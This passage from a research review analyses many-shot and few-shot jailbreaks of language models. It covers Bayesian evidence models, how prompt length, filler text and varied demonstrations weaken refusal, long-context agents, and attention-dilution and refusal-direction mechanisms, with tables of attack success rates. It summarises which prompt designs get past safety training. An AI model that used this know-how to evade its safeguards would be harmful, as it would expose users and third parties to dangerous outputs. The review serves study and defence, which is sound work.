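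The other reason is the benchmark, whose thirteen forbidden scenarios include legal advice, financial advice and health consultation as well as malware and fraud. A model that gives a careful answer to a medical question may count as jailbroken, and no person checks the verdicts, which come from GPT-5. An overall rate of 47% could mean that models comply with almost all the mild requests and refuse almost all the dangerous ones. It is also unclear where the rise ends, because the tests stopped at twelve demonstrations and no model had clearly levelled off by then.

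A second preprint suggests that the form of the prompt matters a lot. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a variant of the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 0% of the time with no harmful examples, 28% with one, 56% with two, 54% with three, 70% with four and 94% with five. The easiest requests needed one example and the hardest needed all five. The two preprints used different requests and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between 29% with four demonstrations in the first preprint and 94% with five in the second is too wide to treat either number as a fixed threshold for GPT-5.4.

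### The two-mode model

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with a Bayesian model that treats each demonstration as evidence about how the assistant in the conversation behaves. It extends the mixture model that Wei and colleagues proposed. In this framework, a language model answers in one of two modes, safe or harmful, and safety training sets the prior $\lambda$, the probability of the harmful mode before any demonstrations.

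The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the harmful mode's probability to the safe mode's. Log-odds of zero mean the two modes are equally likely. A prior of 0.1% for the harmful mode corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.001/0.999)$, or about $-6.9$.

A demonstration of compliance is more probable in the harmful mode than in the safe mode, and the logarithm of that ratio is the evidence it contributes. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence from successive demonstrations adds up. If each contributes the same amount $w$, the log-odds after $n$ demonstrations are

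$$L = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + nw,$$

and the probability of the harmful mode is $1/(1 + e^{-L})$. Plotted against $n$, this probability follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the prior dominates, rises quickly around $L = 0$, and then levels off near one. Here are the values for a prior of 0.1%, with strong demonstrations worth 0.5 units of evidence each and weak ones worth 0.05:

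| Strong demonstrations | Weak demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of harmful mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 40 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 80 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 12 | 120 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 16 | 160 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 20 | 200 | 3.1 | 96% |

The log-odds reach zero after about 14 strong demonstrations ($6.9/0.5$) or about 138 weak ones ($6.9/0.05$). Within each case, every demonstration shifts the log-odds by the same amount, though a chart of the probability would seem to show a boundary. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% takes about 9 strong demonstrations or 88 weak ones, so the curve for weak demonstrations is more stretched out. In this model, few-shot and many-shot attacks are the same process with evidence of different strength, and a language model that resists 5 demonstrations may be partway up the curve.

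If the prior is ten times smaller, the log-odds must move a further 2.3, so an attacker needs about 5 more strong demonstrations or 46 more weak ones. Halving the evidence per demonstration instead doubles the total number needed.

The last step converts modes into outcomes. Zhang and colleagues allow either mode to produce a harmful answer, with probability $p_s$ in the safe mode and a larger probability $p_h$ in the harmful mode. The success rate is then

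$$p_s + (p_h - p_s) \times P(\text{harmful mode}),$$

so it can never fall below the floor $p_s$ or rise above the ceiling $p_h$. A positive floor would explain why some attacks succeed with no demonstrations at all.

### Unequal steps in the data

If the success rate equalled the probability of the harmful mode, the log-odds of success would rise by a constant amount for every four demonstrations. In GPT-5.4's text results, the log-odds rise from −2.1 to −0.9, −0.6 and −0.1, in steps of about 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The variation between runs is far too small to explain why the steps shrink after the first, though it could explain the difference between the second and the third.

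The floor and ceiling can account for some unevenness. Qwen3-VL 2B's text results rise in log-odds steps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If its harmful mode yields a harmful answer 80% of the time and its safe mode never does, dividing each success rate by 0.8 gives the implied probability of the harmful mode. The log-odds of that probability rise in nearly equal steps of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.77. But the same assumption implies that Qwen3-VL 2B was in its harmful mode 46% of the time before it saw any demonstrations, which would be strange for a safety-trained model. The close fit is also weak support, because the two-mode model has four adjustable quantities and the sweep has only four points.

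No S-shaped curve fits GPT-5.4's results, whatever its floor or ceiling. The model's success rate rose by 18.4, 6.5 and 11.2 points in successive steps. On an S-shaped curve, the gains from equal steps can grow and then shrink, but they cannot shrink and then grow again, and changing the floor or ceiling only rescales them. Qwen3-VL 30B, Kimi-VL and Gemini show the same dip in gains in their text results. Chance could explain the dip in one model, but it is a less plausible explanation for four, unless something they shared, such as a weak set of demonstrations, affected them all.

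Overlap between demonstrations could explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues' default prompts draw on four categories of harm, so the examples would start to repeat a category from the fifth demonstration onwards. The fuller version of their model subtracts evidence when demonstrations overlap in this way. When all eight demonstrations came from a single category, GPT-5.4's text rate was 26%, lower than the 29% it reached with four demonstrations in the main sweep. The multi-turn gains also slow at about the point where categories would start to repeat. GPT-5.4's log-odds rose by roughly 0.3 per demonstration up to the fourth and by 0.1 from there to the eighth. However, redundancy would not explain why the gains picked up again after eight demonstrations in the main sweep.

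Zhang and colleagues tested the model in two other ways. First, they fitted an S-shaped curve to part of their data, using the number, strength and variety of the demonstrations and the share that were harmful. The curve predicted the remaining success rates with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. That is a respectable result, but the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose only 6.5 points between four and eight demonstrations, so an error this large can hide the irregular steps. They also don't report trying other curves, which might have done equally well. Second, they sorted Qwen3-VL 8B's internal encodings into clusters and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. The two clusters could correspond to refusals and answers, which would differ whether or not the language model weighs demonstrations as evidence.

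A similar model that doesn't assume constant steps has stronger support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant with an undesirable personality, such as a psychopathic one. They found S-shaped curves, but the total evidence grew more slowly than the number of demonstrations, in proportion to that number raised to a power below one. On held-out data, their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

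Besides fitting curves, Bigelow and colleagues added a vector to the language model's internal activations that pushed it towards or away from the personality. This shifted the whole curve, so the behaviour changed after fewer or more demonstrations, as expected if the vector had changed the model's prior. However, they used the same kind of yes-or-no personality questions as Anil and colleagues, not harmful requests.

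The GPT-5.4 results also fit better if each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. If the total evidence grew with the square root of the number of demonstrations and matched the measured total at twelve, the three steps would be about 1.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The measured steps were 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Diminishing evidence would also reduce the conflict with the power law of Anil and colleagues, in which the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer falls fastest at the start. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence, the negative log-likelihood would fall by the same amount each time until the harmful mode became likely.

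Whether each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence matters most when someone uses tests with few demonstrations to predict results with many. With a prior of 0.1% and a first demonstration that adds 0.5 units of evidence, the odds become even at 14 demonstrations if each later one adds the same amount, but at about 191 if the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

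## Prompt length itself weakens refusal

Most experiments described so far raise shot count and context length together. Kim and colleagues varied them separately and concluded that length matters more, regardless of what fills the prompt. If they are right, shot count is only a rough measure of length, and models may also become less safe in long sessions that contain no attack.

### Models, requests and instructions

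The study covers Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7, 14 and 72 billion), with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues dropped any target request that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered when asked directly. That left 50 requests, so each answer counts for two percentage points. They ran each test five times with the examples in a different order and used GPT-4o as the judge.

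Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with demonstrations or other text, and ended with the target request. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the instruction: a neutral one, a role-play that pushed for compliance, and an openly malicious one. They used the role-play version for the rest of the study because it showed the pattern of interest most clearly. The success rates below are for that version unless otherwise noted.

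### The same length with different shot counts

The density test fills the whole 128,000-token window with 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | 128 demonstrations | 512 demonstrations | 2,048 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 87 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
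| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 85 | 80 |

Using sixteen times as many demonstrations did not raise the success rate, apart from a few points on Qwen 14B. Changing their length while keeping their number fixed had a large effect. On Qwen 7B, attacks with 128 demonstrations succeeded 2% of the time when the demonstrations took up about 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 tokens and 92% at 128,000.

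The increase near the full length is also too abrupt for the smooth curve that Anil and colleagues describe. On Llama 70B, doubling the number of medium demonstrations from 256 to 512 raised the success rate from 4% to 85%. A power law would need an exponent above 4 to rise that fast, while the exponent for Claude 2.0 on deception was roughly 0.7.

Length predicts success less well in the middle of the range. At about 8,000 tokens, Llama 70B complied with 6% of requests after 8 long demonstrations, 2% after 32 medium ones and 68% after 128 short ones. A gap of more than 60 percentage points between prompts of equal length is hard to reconcile with the claim that length is the main factor, though Kim and colleagues say that density only shifts the point at which success begins to decline.

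### Three phases

Kim and colleagues describe most models as vulnerable at 512 to 1,024 tokens, with attack success then falling before it rose again near the maximum length. The next table shows success rates in per cent for the medium demonstrations, of about 250 tokens each.

| Demonstrations | Tokens (approx.) | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
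| 0 | 0 | 10 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 250 | 21 | 79 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 47 |
| 2 | 500 | 6 | 70 | 26 | 36 | 10 | 49 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9 | 45 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 34 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 9 | 29 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 16,000 | 4 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 256 | 64,000 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 128,000 | 87 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Llama 70B shows all three phases clearly, but the pattern is weaker or incomplete in the other models. Qwen 7B has a large rebound but only a small early peak, Qwen 72B's rebound is only about two answers out of 50, and the two smaller Llama models have no rebound.

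The early peak may depend on a few particular examples. With one demonstration, Llama 3B scored exactly 14% in all five runs, which suggests that every run used the same example, since shuffling has no effect on a single example. When Kim and colleagues compared different harmful demonstrations in a separate test, Llama 70B's success rate with a single demonstration averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. A different first example could therefore have made the peak much higher or removed it.

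For Llama 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as the shot count rose, even though the success rate stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the negative log-likelihood, which tends to fall in longer prompts anyway. But Anil and colleagues would expect the same pattern from a model that is becoming more likely to comply and hasn't yet done so in a sampled answer.

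### Harmless, repeated and meaningless filler

The strongest evidence for a length effect comes from prompts without harmful demonstrations. Kim and colleagues filled the window with harmless questions and answers, a single exchange repeated over and over, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. At about 128,000 tokens, the success rates in per cent were:

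| Content of the window | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | 87 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Harmless demonstrations | 71 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 33 |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 79 |
| One harmless demonstration, repeated | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
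| Essays | 68 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 76 |
| Meaningless prose | 18 | 27 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 95 |

Attacks on Llama 70B succeeded 95% of the time when the prompt was filled with meaningless prose, more often than when it contained hundreds of examples of compliance. The added text therefore doesn't need to be harmful. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond from harmless demonstrations, which still show an assistant answering every question. That can't explain the results with prose, which contains no assistant.

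The same table is evidence that length is not the whole explanation. The prompts in all eight rows are nearly the same length, yet success ranges from 15% to 95% on Llama 70B and from 4% to 87% on Qwen 7B. Which prompts worked also depended on the model. Essays worked well on Qwen 7B and poorly on Llama 70B, while repeated exchanges showed the opposite pattern.

Some of the largest effects came from short prompts. A single harmless exchange raised the attack success rate on Llama 70B from 3% to 83%, and the rate stayed between 83% and 90% with up to eight exchanges, or about 2,000 tokens. Harmful demonstrations of the same size never raised it above 49%. All of these prompts were far shorter than the model's context window.

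Kim and colleagues write that harmless demonstrations worked better than harmful ones on Llama models at every length, but their detailed results are more mixed. Harmful demonstrations did better on Llama 70B at the full length (85% to 33%) and on Llama 3B with two demonstrations (36% to 10%).

They also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model whose safety filters they could switch off. It complied with 14% of requests without demonstrations, a peak of 46% after four harmful demonstrations, and 31% after 512. Long filler made this model refuse more often. Essays raised compliance to 49% at moderate lengths, but it was only 0.6% in the longest prompts. Repeating one harmful exchange 512 times lowered compliance to 0.8%.

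### The base model and the tuned model

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison of harmful and harmless demonstrations on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. The base model gave more harmful answers after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, which produced few. The tuned model showed the reverse, though at low rates. Attacks on it succeeded at most 10% of the time with harmful demonstrations and up to 22% with harmless ones.

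Instruction tuning therefore seems to have reduced one weakness and introduced or exposed another. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may explain this result. A model trained to recognise a run of harmful exchanges would be more likely to refuse after one, but harmless text would not have that effect. If so, the comparison on Llama models reflects that training more than the general effect of harmful content on models.

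The reversal also conflicts with the study's conclusion that the weakness lies in model architecture. The base and tuned versions have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training. Still, the base model's low rate with harmless demonstrations is hard to interpret, because the model had no training in refusal and may have continued the text without answering the question.

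### How much the instruction contributes

All the filler tests used an instruction that itself pushed for compliance. In the first comparison, Kim and colleagues also tried a neutral instruction with harmful demonstrations, and the early weak point and the decline disappeared. None of the six larger models went above 10% until the prompt reached its full length of 512 demonstrations, where the neutral instruction gave 92% on Qwen 7B, 78% on Llama 70B, 22% on Qwen 14B, 4% on Qwen 72B and zero on the two smaller Llama models. The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, settled at about 40% from around 32,000 tokens whatever the instruction.

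The malicious instruction may account for most of the attack's initial success and lose influence as more text separates it from the target request, which would explain the decline. With no demonstrations, the instruction had a success rate of 97% on Qwen 7B and 87% on Llama 70B. After 64 harmful demonstrations, those rates fell to zero and 2%. If this explanation is right, the added length favours safety in the middle phase because it weakens the attacker's instruction before it weakens the model's safety training.

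The rebound persists on Qwen 7B and Llama 70B under the neutral instruction, so the instruction can't be its cause. But Kim and colleagues tested the neutral instruction only with harmful demonstrations. Testing it with harmless filler would show most directly whether length alone weakens refusal.

### Refusal in long harmless contexts

Later studies come closer to that test. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) examines harmful requests that a model has to infer. As a control, the researchers placed 100 plainly worded requests from AdvBench inside long contexts and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

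Gemini 3 Flash accounts for about half of that decline. Its refusal rate fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while the other fourteen models averaged about 97% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100%. For most of these models, a long harmless context did little to weaken refusal of an explicit request.

Three features of the test may make the models look safer than they are. The requests come from a well-known benchmark, which developers have had years to train against. Fu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the judge gives the answer the maximum harm score of 5, so partial compliance counts as safe. And the longest contexts are 64,000 tokens, half the length at which refusal broke down in Qwen 7B and Llama 70B.

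Long-running agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, build up long contexts in normal use. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four of these agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks such as fraud and disinformation. They placed up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description, using random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles and other tasks.

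Padding the prompt with random tokens after the task affected each model's refusal rate differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. It is unclear how far its rate fell, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the main text describes it as half the original. GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths and more often near its limit of 128,000 tokens.

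Refusal rates alone are a misleading measure of safety here, because the agents also became less able to do the tasks. On harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Grok refused fewer harmful tasks but was too impaired to complete them. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had causes other than safety training, so GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate may not reflect better judgement.

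They found that agents sometimes refused only after starting to use tools. This is a more practical risk, because an agent that stops halfway may already have done something harmful. These late refusals were relatively more common in long contexts, especially with Grok. However, random tokens are a poor substitute for the code and tool output that fill a working agent's context, so these rates may not carry over to real sessions.

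### Long-context ability and the rebound

The collapse in ability is another possible explanation for the rebound that Kim and colleagues found near 128,000 tokens. A model that can no longer use its prompt properly may fail to recognise a harmful request, just as it would fail at other tasks. Kim and colleagues connect their results to earlier findings that models perform worse on long inputs, but acknowledge that they have not established a mechanism.

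Several details fit this explanation. The rebound comes only in the last doubling of length, at the limit of what the models support. Kim and colleagues also used a technique that extends the range of positions the Qwen models can handle. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a much larger context window, shows no comparable rebound at these lengths. If the explanation is correct, a model with a longer usable window would refuse reliably up to a greater length, and 128,000 tokens would have no special significance.

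The judging method could exaggerate the effect. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify answers mainly by whether the model accepted or refused the request, and they checked its accuracy on examples from public datasets. A rambling answer that didn't refuse might count as harmful even if it contained nothing useful. Checking the answers to the longest prompts by hand would show how often this happened.

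The content of the prompt still mattered at the full length, so poor ability doesn't explain everything. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 87% of requests after varied harmful demonstrations, but only 4% after one harmful demonstration repeated 512 times. If length alone had made the model unable to recognise harm, both prompts should have had a similar effect, unless repetitive text is much easier to process. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how well the models answered ordinary questions after the same prompts, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

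### The same length with different content

Other experiments hold length roughly constant and change what the prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues gave models eight demonstrations and varied how many were harmful. These are the success rates for text attacks, in per cent, next to the rates with no demonstrations:

| Harmful demonstrations out of eight | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 8B |
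|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 12.2 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| Four | 28.6 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| Six | 34.8 | 36.1 | 50.3 |
| Eight | 35.7 | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| No demonstrations at all | 10.8 | 19.3 | 21.5 |

When only two of the eight demonstrations were harmful, GPT-5.4 was barely more likely to comply than with no demonstrations, and Gemini was slightly less likely. The longer prompt alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

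Comparing these figures with the main sweep more directly separates the effect of length from that of harmful content. With four harmful demonstrations alone, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 29.2% of the time. Adding four benign demonstrations roughly doubled the demonstration text, and the success rate was 28.6%. The added benign demonstrations lowered the success rate in all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 0.6 to 8 percentage points.

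Benign demonstrations may themselves affect refusal, though. Zhang and colleagues treat them as evidence for safe behaviour and give refusals as an example. If the benign demonstrations in this test contained refusals, they would have made the model more likely to refuse and hidden any effect of length. Eight demonstrations also make a short prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about the rebound at 128,000 tokens.

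Anil and colleagues found that the content of longer prompts also affects whether the attack works. They tested requests about deception using demonstrations from other topics. When every demonstration was about discrimination, the attack failed on Claude 2.0. When the demonstrations came from all the categories except deception, it worked as well as the ordinary attack, which used demonstrations about deception. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern. The discrimination-only and mixed prompts had the same shot count and presumably similar lengths, so neither shot count nor length explains why only the mixed prompts worked.

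Variety also mattered in the more recent tests by Zhang and colleagues. With eight harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 on text rose from 26% when they all came from one category to 42% when they came from eight. One interpretation is that varied examples suggest an assistant that answers anything, rather than one that makes an exception for a single topic.

Long conversations also appear to weaken refusal, although this comparison is less controlled. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused. Nearly all responses were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were by the eleventh. Eleven turns probably use far fewer tokens than the 64,000 that most models tolerated in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

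An automatic classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in those conversations, but the model's responses didn't recover. Earlier concessions still in the context could explain this. The researchers caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause, because the simulated user can pursue a harmful aim indirectly through messages that look safe.

### The disagreement over topic diversity

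Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied demonstrations. They compared their mixed set with six sets that each covered one topic, such as crime or privacy, and no topic was best across all models. They suggest that Anil and colleagues got a different result because of where the demonstrations came from. Kim and colleagues took their mixed set from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. If the attack depends on harmful patterns that the target model hasn't seen, public examples would be weaker. Attackers would then have to produce large amounts of new material, which would make the attack less practical.

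This explanation weakens the claim that content hardly matters, because novelty is a property of the content. Kim and colleagues' data provide a partial test of the explanation, since they built the single-topic sets partly from answers they generated with an uncensored model. These sets sometimes produced much more compliance than the mixed set. At roughly 32,000 tokens, Llama 3B complied with 32% to 100% of requests after single-topic demonstrations and 6% after the mixed medium ones. At the full length, Qwen 14B complied with 32% to 72% after the single-topic sets and 14% after the mixed set.

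These gaps could be an effect of novelty, but the sets also differ in topic and in the length of each demonstration. The results are also erratic. With demonstrations about privacy, Llama 3B's success rate was 84% after four demonstrations, 0% after eight, 100% after 256, and 0% again at the full length.

The two studies also test diversity differently. Kim and colleagues measured how well each topic set worked on the same mixture of 50 target requests. Anil and colleagues excluded the target's topic from the demonstrations and tested whether compliance would carry over to it. A narrow set could do well on the first test and still fail the second. Repeating the second test on the Llama and Qwen models, with newly generated demonstrations and prompts of equal length, would show whether the disagreement comes from the models, the data or the design.

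## Attention dilution and representation drift

Kim and colleagues found that long prompts can weaken refusal even when they contain nothing harmful, but did not establish how. One possible explanation is attention dilution, in which a smaller share of the model's attention is left for safety-relevant tokens. A newer account of the demonstrations' effect is that they shift the model's internal encoding of the target request, much as training on harmful examples would, until it resembles the encoding of a harmless request.

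### How attention weights shrink

An attention head converts its scores into weights with the softmax function. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sum runs over every token the head can see. Suppose one token scores higher than each of $N$ others by an amount $\delta$, and the others all score the same. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + N}.$$

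With an advantage of 5, the token counts as much as $e^5$, or about 148, ordinary tokens. The table shows the token's share of the attention, the share of a 20-token request whose tokens all have that advantage, and the advantage a single token would need to keep a 13% share.

| Other tokens | One token, advantage 5 | 20-token request, advantage 5 | Advantage needed for 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 97% | 2.7 |
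| 1,000 | 13% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 23% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 2.9% | 9.6 |

The request gets as much attention as nearly 3,000 ordinary tokens, so a hundred others barely reduce its share. Its share drops to half at about 3,000 others, and far beyond that point, each tenfold increase in tokens cuts it roughly tenfold. To keep a constant share, a token needs a score advantage that grows with the logarithm of the length, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase. The softmax allows this, and training on long documents might produce attention heads that behave this way. That could be why GPT-5.2 and the Claude models tested by Fu and colleagues still refused plain harmful requests at 64,000 tokens.

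Attention scores vary among real tokens. Another token that scores as high as the request token takes as much attention from it as 148 ordinary tokens do, so a short text with high-scoring tokens can dilute attention to the request as much as a long text of ordinary ones.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Attention dilution alone does not easily explain the results. In the filler tests, success varied widely among fillers of the same length, which dilution could explain only if some fillers drew much more attention than others. Short prompts should cause little dilution, yet a few demonstrations were often enough on Vicuna, as was a single harmless exchange on Llama 70B.

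Dilution predicts that a safety reminder will help more near the end of the prompt than at the start only if we also assume that attention heads give higher scores to recent tokens. The softmax alone doesn't favor either position, because a reminder in either place competes with the same number of tokens when the model begins its answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that a refusal example works far better at the end, but this result supports the assumption about recent tokens more than it supports dilution.

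Attention dilution can explain many-shot attacks only if refusal depends on attention to the target request in particular, or to a safety instruction. If refusal depended on attention to harmful wording anywhere in the prompt, each harmful demonstration would add more of that wording and should make refusal more likely.

### Attention to the harmful request

An early paper, *Feint and Attack* (2024), reported that Llama 2 7B's attention is highest on sensitive words, such as nouns, when it processes a harmful request. The evidence linking attention to successful jailbreaks was preliminary and correlational.

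*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) tracks a model's attention to a harmful request over the course of an attack. It measures this attention at the moment the model starts its answer and divides it by the attention the same request receives without an attack. The tests used 100 AdvBench requests and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, the median ratio in Gemma 2 9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the optimisation. The string stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so the drop came from changes in its content.

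Memory limits restricted Hu and colleagues' test of the many-shot attack to eight demonstrations, which makes it a few-shot attack by the usual count. They replaced a share of the tokens in the demonstrations with a placeholder letter and then restored them in steps, rather than adding demonstrations one by one. As more of the text returned, success rose and attention to the request fell. Because the prompt stayed roughly the same length, this is evidence that meaningful text competes with the request for attention, but it provides little information about how attention changes between 8 and 256 demonstrations.

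Hu and colleagues tested whether attention affects refusal by dividing the attention scores by a number below one, which widens the gaps between them. If a token scores 5 higher than each of 100,000 others, a divisor of 0.5 doubles its lead to 10 and raises its share of attention from 0.15% to 18%. On jailbreak prompts that had all worked before, the change cut the average success rate across the four models to 51%, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

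This is weaker support for dilution than it appears. The set contained only successful prompts, so any disturbance to the model could lower the success rate but not raise it. Sharpening also shifts attention toward the tokens that already score highest, which may belong to the attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might then miss the harmful intent and give an answer useless to the attacker, which would also count as a failed attack. They also pooled four kinds of attack, so the average doesn't show how much sharpening helped against demonstrations.

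### The refusal signal in long reasoning

Other researchers have measured refusal more directly inside the model. They subtract its average encoding of harmless prompts from its average encoding of harmful prompts and call the difference the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models that adding this direction to the encoding of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it, and removing it from the encoding of a harmful prompt makes the model comply (summarised in *Revisiting JBShield*, 2026).

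Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found the same in Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then placed between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of harmless puzzle-solving in the model's reasoning. The longer the reasoning, the smaller the refusal component, the part of the encoding that lies along the refusal direction. The component shrank most in the later layers and changed little for harmless requests. They call this shrinkage refusal dilution.

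None of this text showed an assistant complying with a harmful request, so the refusal signal can weaken without harmful demonstrations, as the filler tests also suggested. But the interventions that established the direction's causal role used standard benchmark requests rather than the long puzzle prompts, so they don't show how much of the compliance in long reasoning comes from the weaker signal.

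The link to attention is less clear than the name suggests. For reasoning of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle text in the same original prompt. They report that attention shifts away from the harmful request as the reasoning grows. However, extra reasoning tokens increase the softmax denominator that both quantities share, which shrinks both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Within a head, the ratio can fall only if the request's scores fall relative to the puzzle's, so it measures that change and not dilution in the strict sense.

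Zhao and colleagues also disabled selected attention heads and concluded that some contribute causally to the effect. Disabling a head can show that refusal depends on it, but not that refusal fails in a long prompt because the head's attention has spread too thinly.

### A test on safety classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates dilution from length most carefully, but it tested a different kind of system. Its safety classifiers are language models that label a text as safe or unsafe and don't answer it. The researchers placed unsafe passages in Wikipedia text that they had screened for harmful content, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they repeated the unsafe passage to fill the same length, so the text grew longer without reducing the share of unsafe material.

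With harmless filler, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. With repetition instead of filler, it fell from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the loss, but detection still declines when nothing dilutes the unsafe material. The classifiers recognised safe passages about as well at every length.

Chen, Wu and Hu then measured attention in six of the classifiers at the point where each outputs its verdict. In texts padded with harmless filler, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest text to the longest, which was 128 times as long. If attention were spread evenly over the text, attention to a passage of fixed length would fall 128-fold. When the unsafe passage filled the text, attention to it rose.

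Across the six classifiers and eight lengths, those that kept more attention on the unsafe passage also detected it more often, with a correlation of 0.56 after allowing for length. The 48 points behind this figure come from only six models, and lasting differences between the models could produce much of it. The interventions are more informative:

| Change to the classifier's input or attention | Unsafe passages caught |
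|---|---|
| Keep only the unsafe passage | from 47.8% to 70.2% |
| Keep an equal amount of random filler instead | from 47.8% to 24.0% |
| Multiply attention to the passage by 8 in selected heads | up by 6.4 points |
| Do the same in randomly chosen heads | down by 0.1 to 0.3 points |

Shortening the text helped only when the unsafe passage remained in it. Boosting attention to the passage also helped, so attention does affect the verdict. But the boost recovered less than a third as much as removing the filler did, even though it was applied to the 5% of heads that best picked out unsafe text. Attention in these heads is probably only part of what goes wrong.

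The same work includes many-shot prompts, where harmful text fills the whole context, as in the repetition test. As these prompts grew sixteenfold in length, detection fell from 93% to 39%. Part of this drop came from one classifier, because the demonstrations disrupted the format of its verdicts. Still, a shrinking share of unsafe text can't explain the drop, because these prompts consist entirely of unsafe text. Classifiers also have to notice harmful material anywhere in the prompt, while a chat model has to refuse one request at the end, which an attention head that favours recent tokens would make easier.

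### The drift experiment

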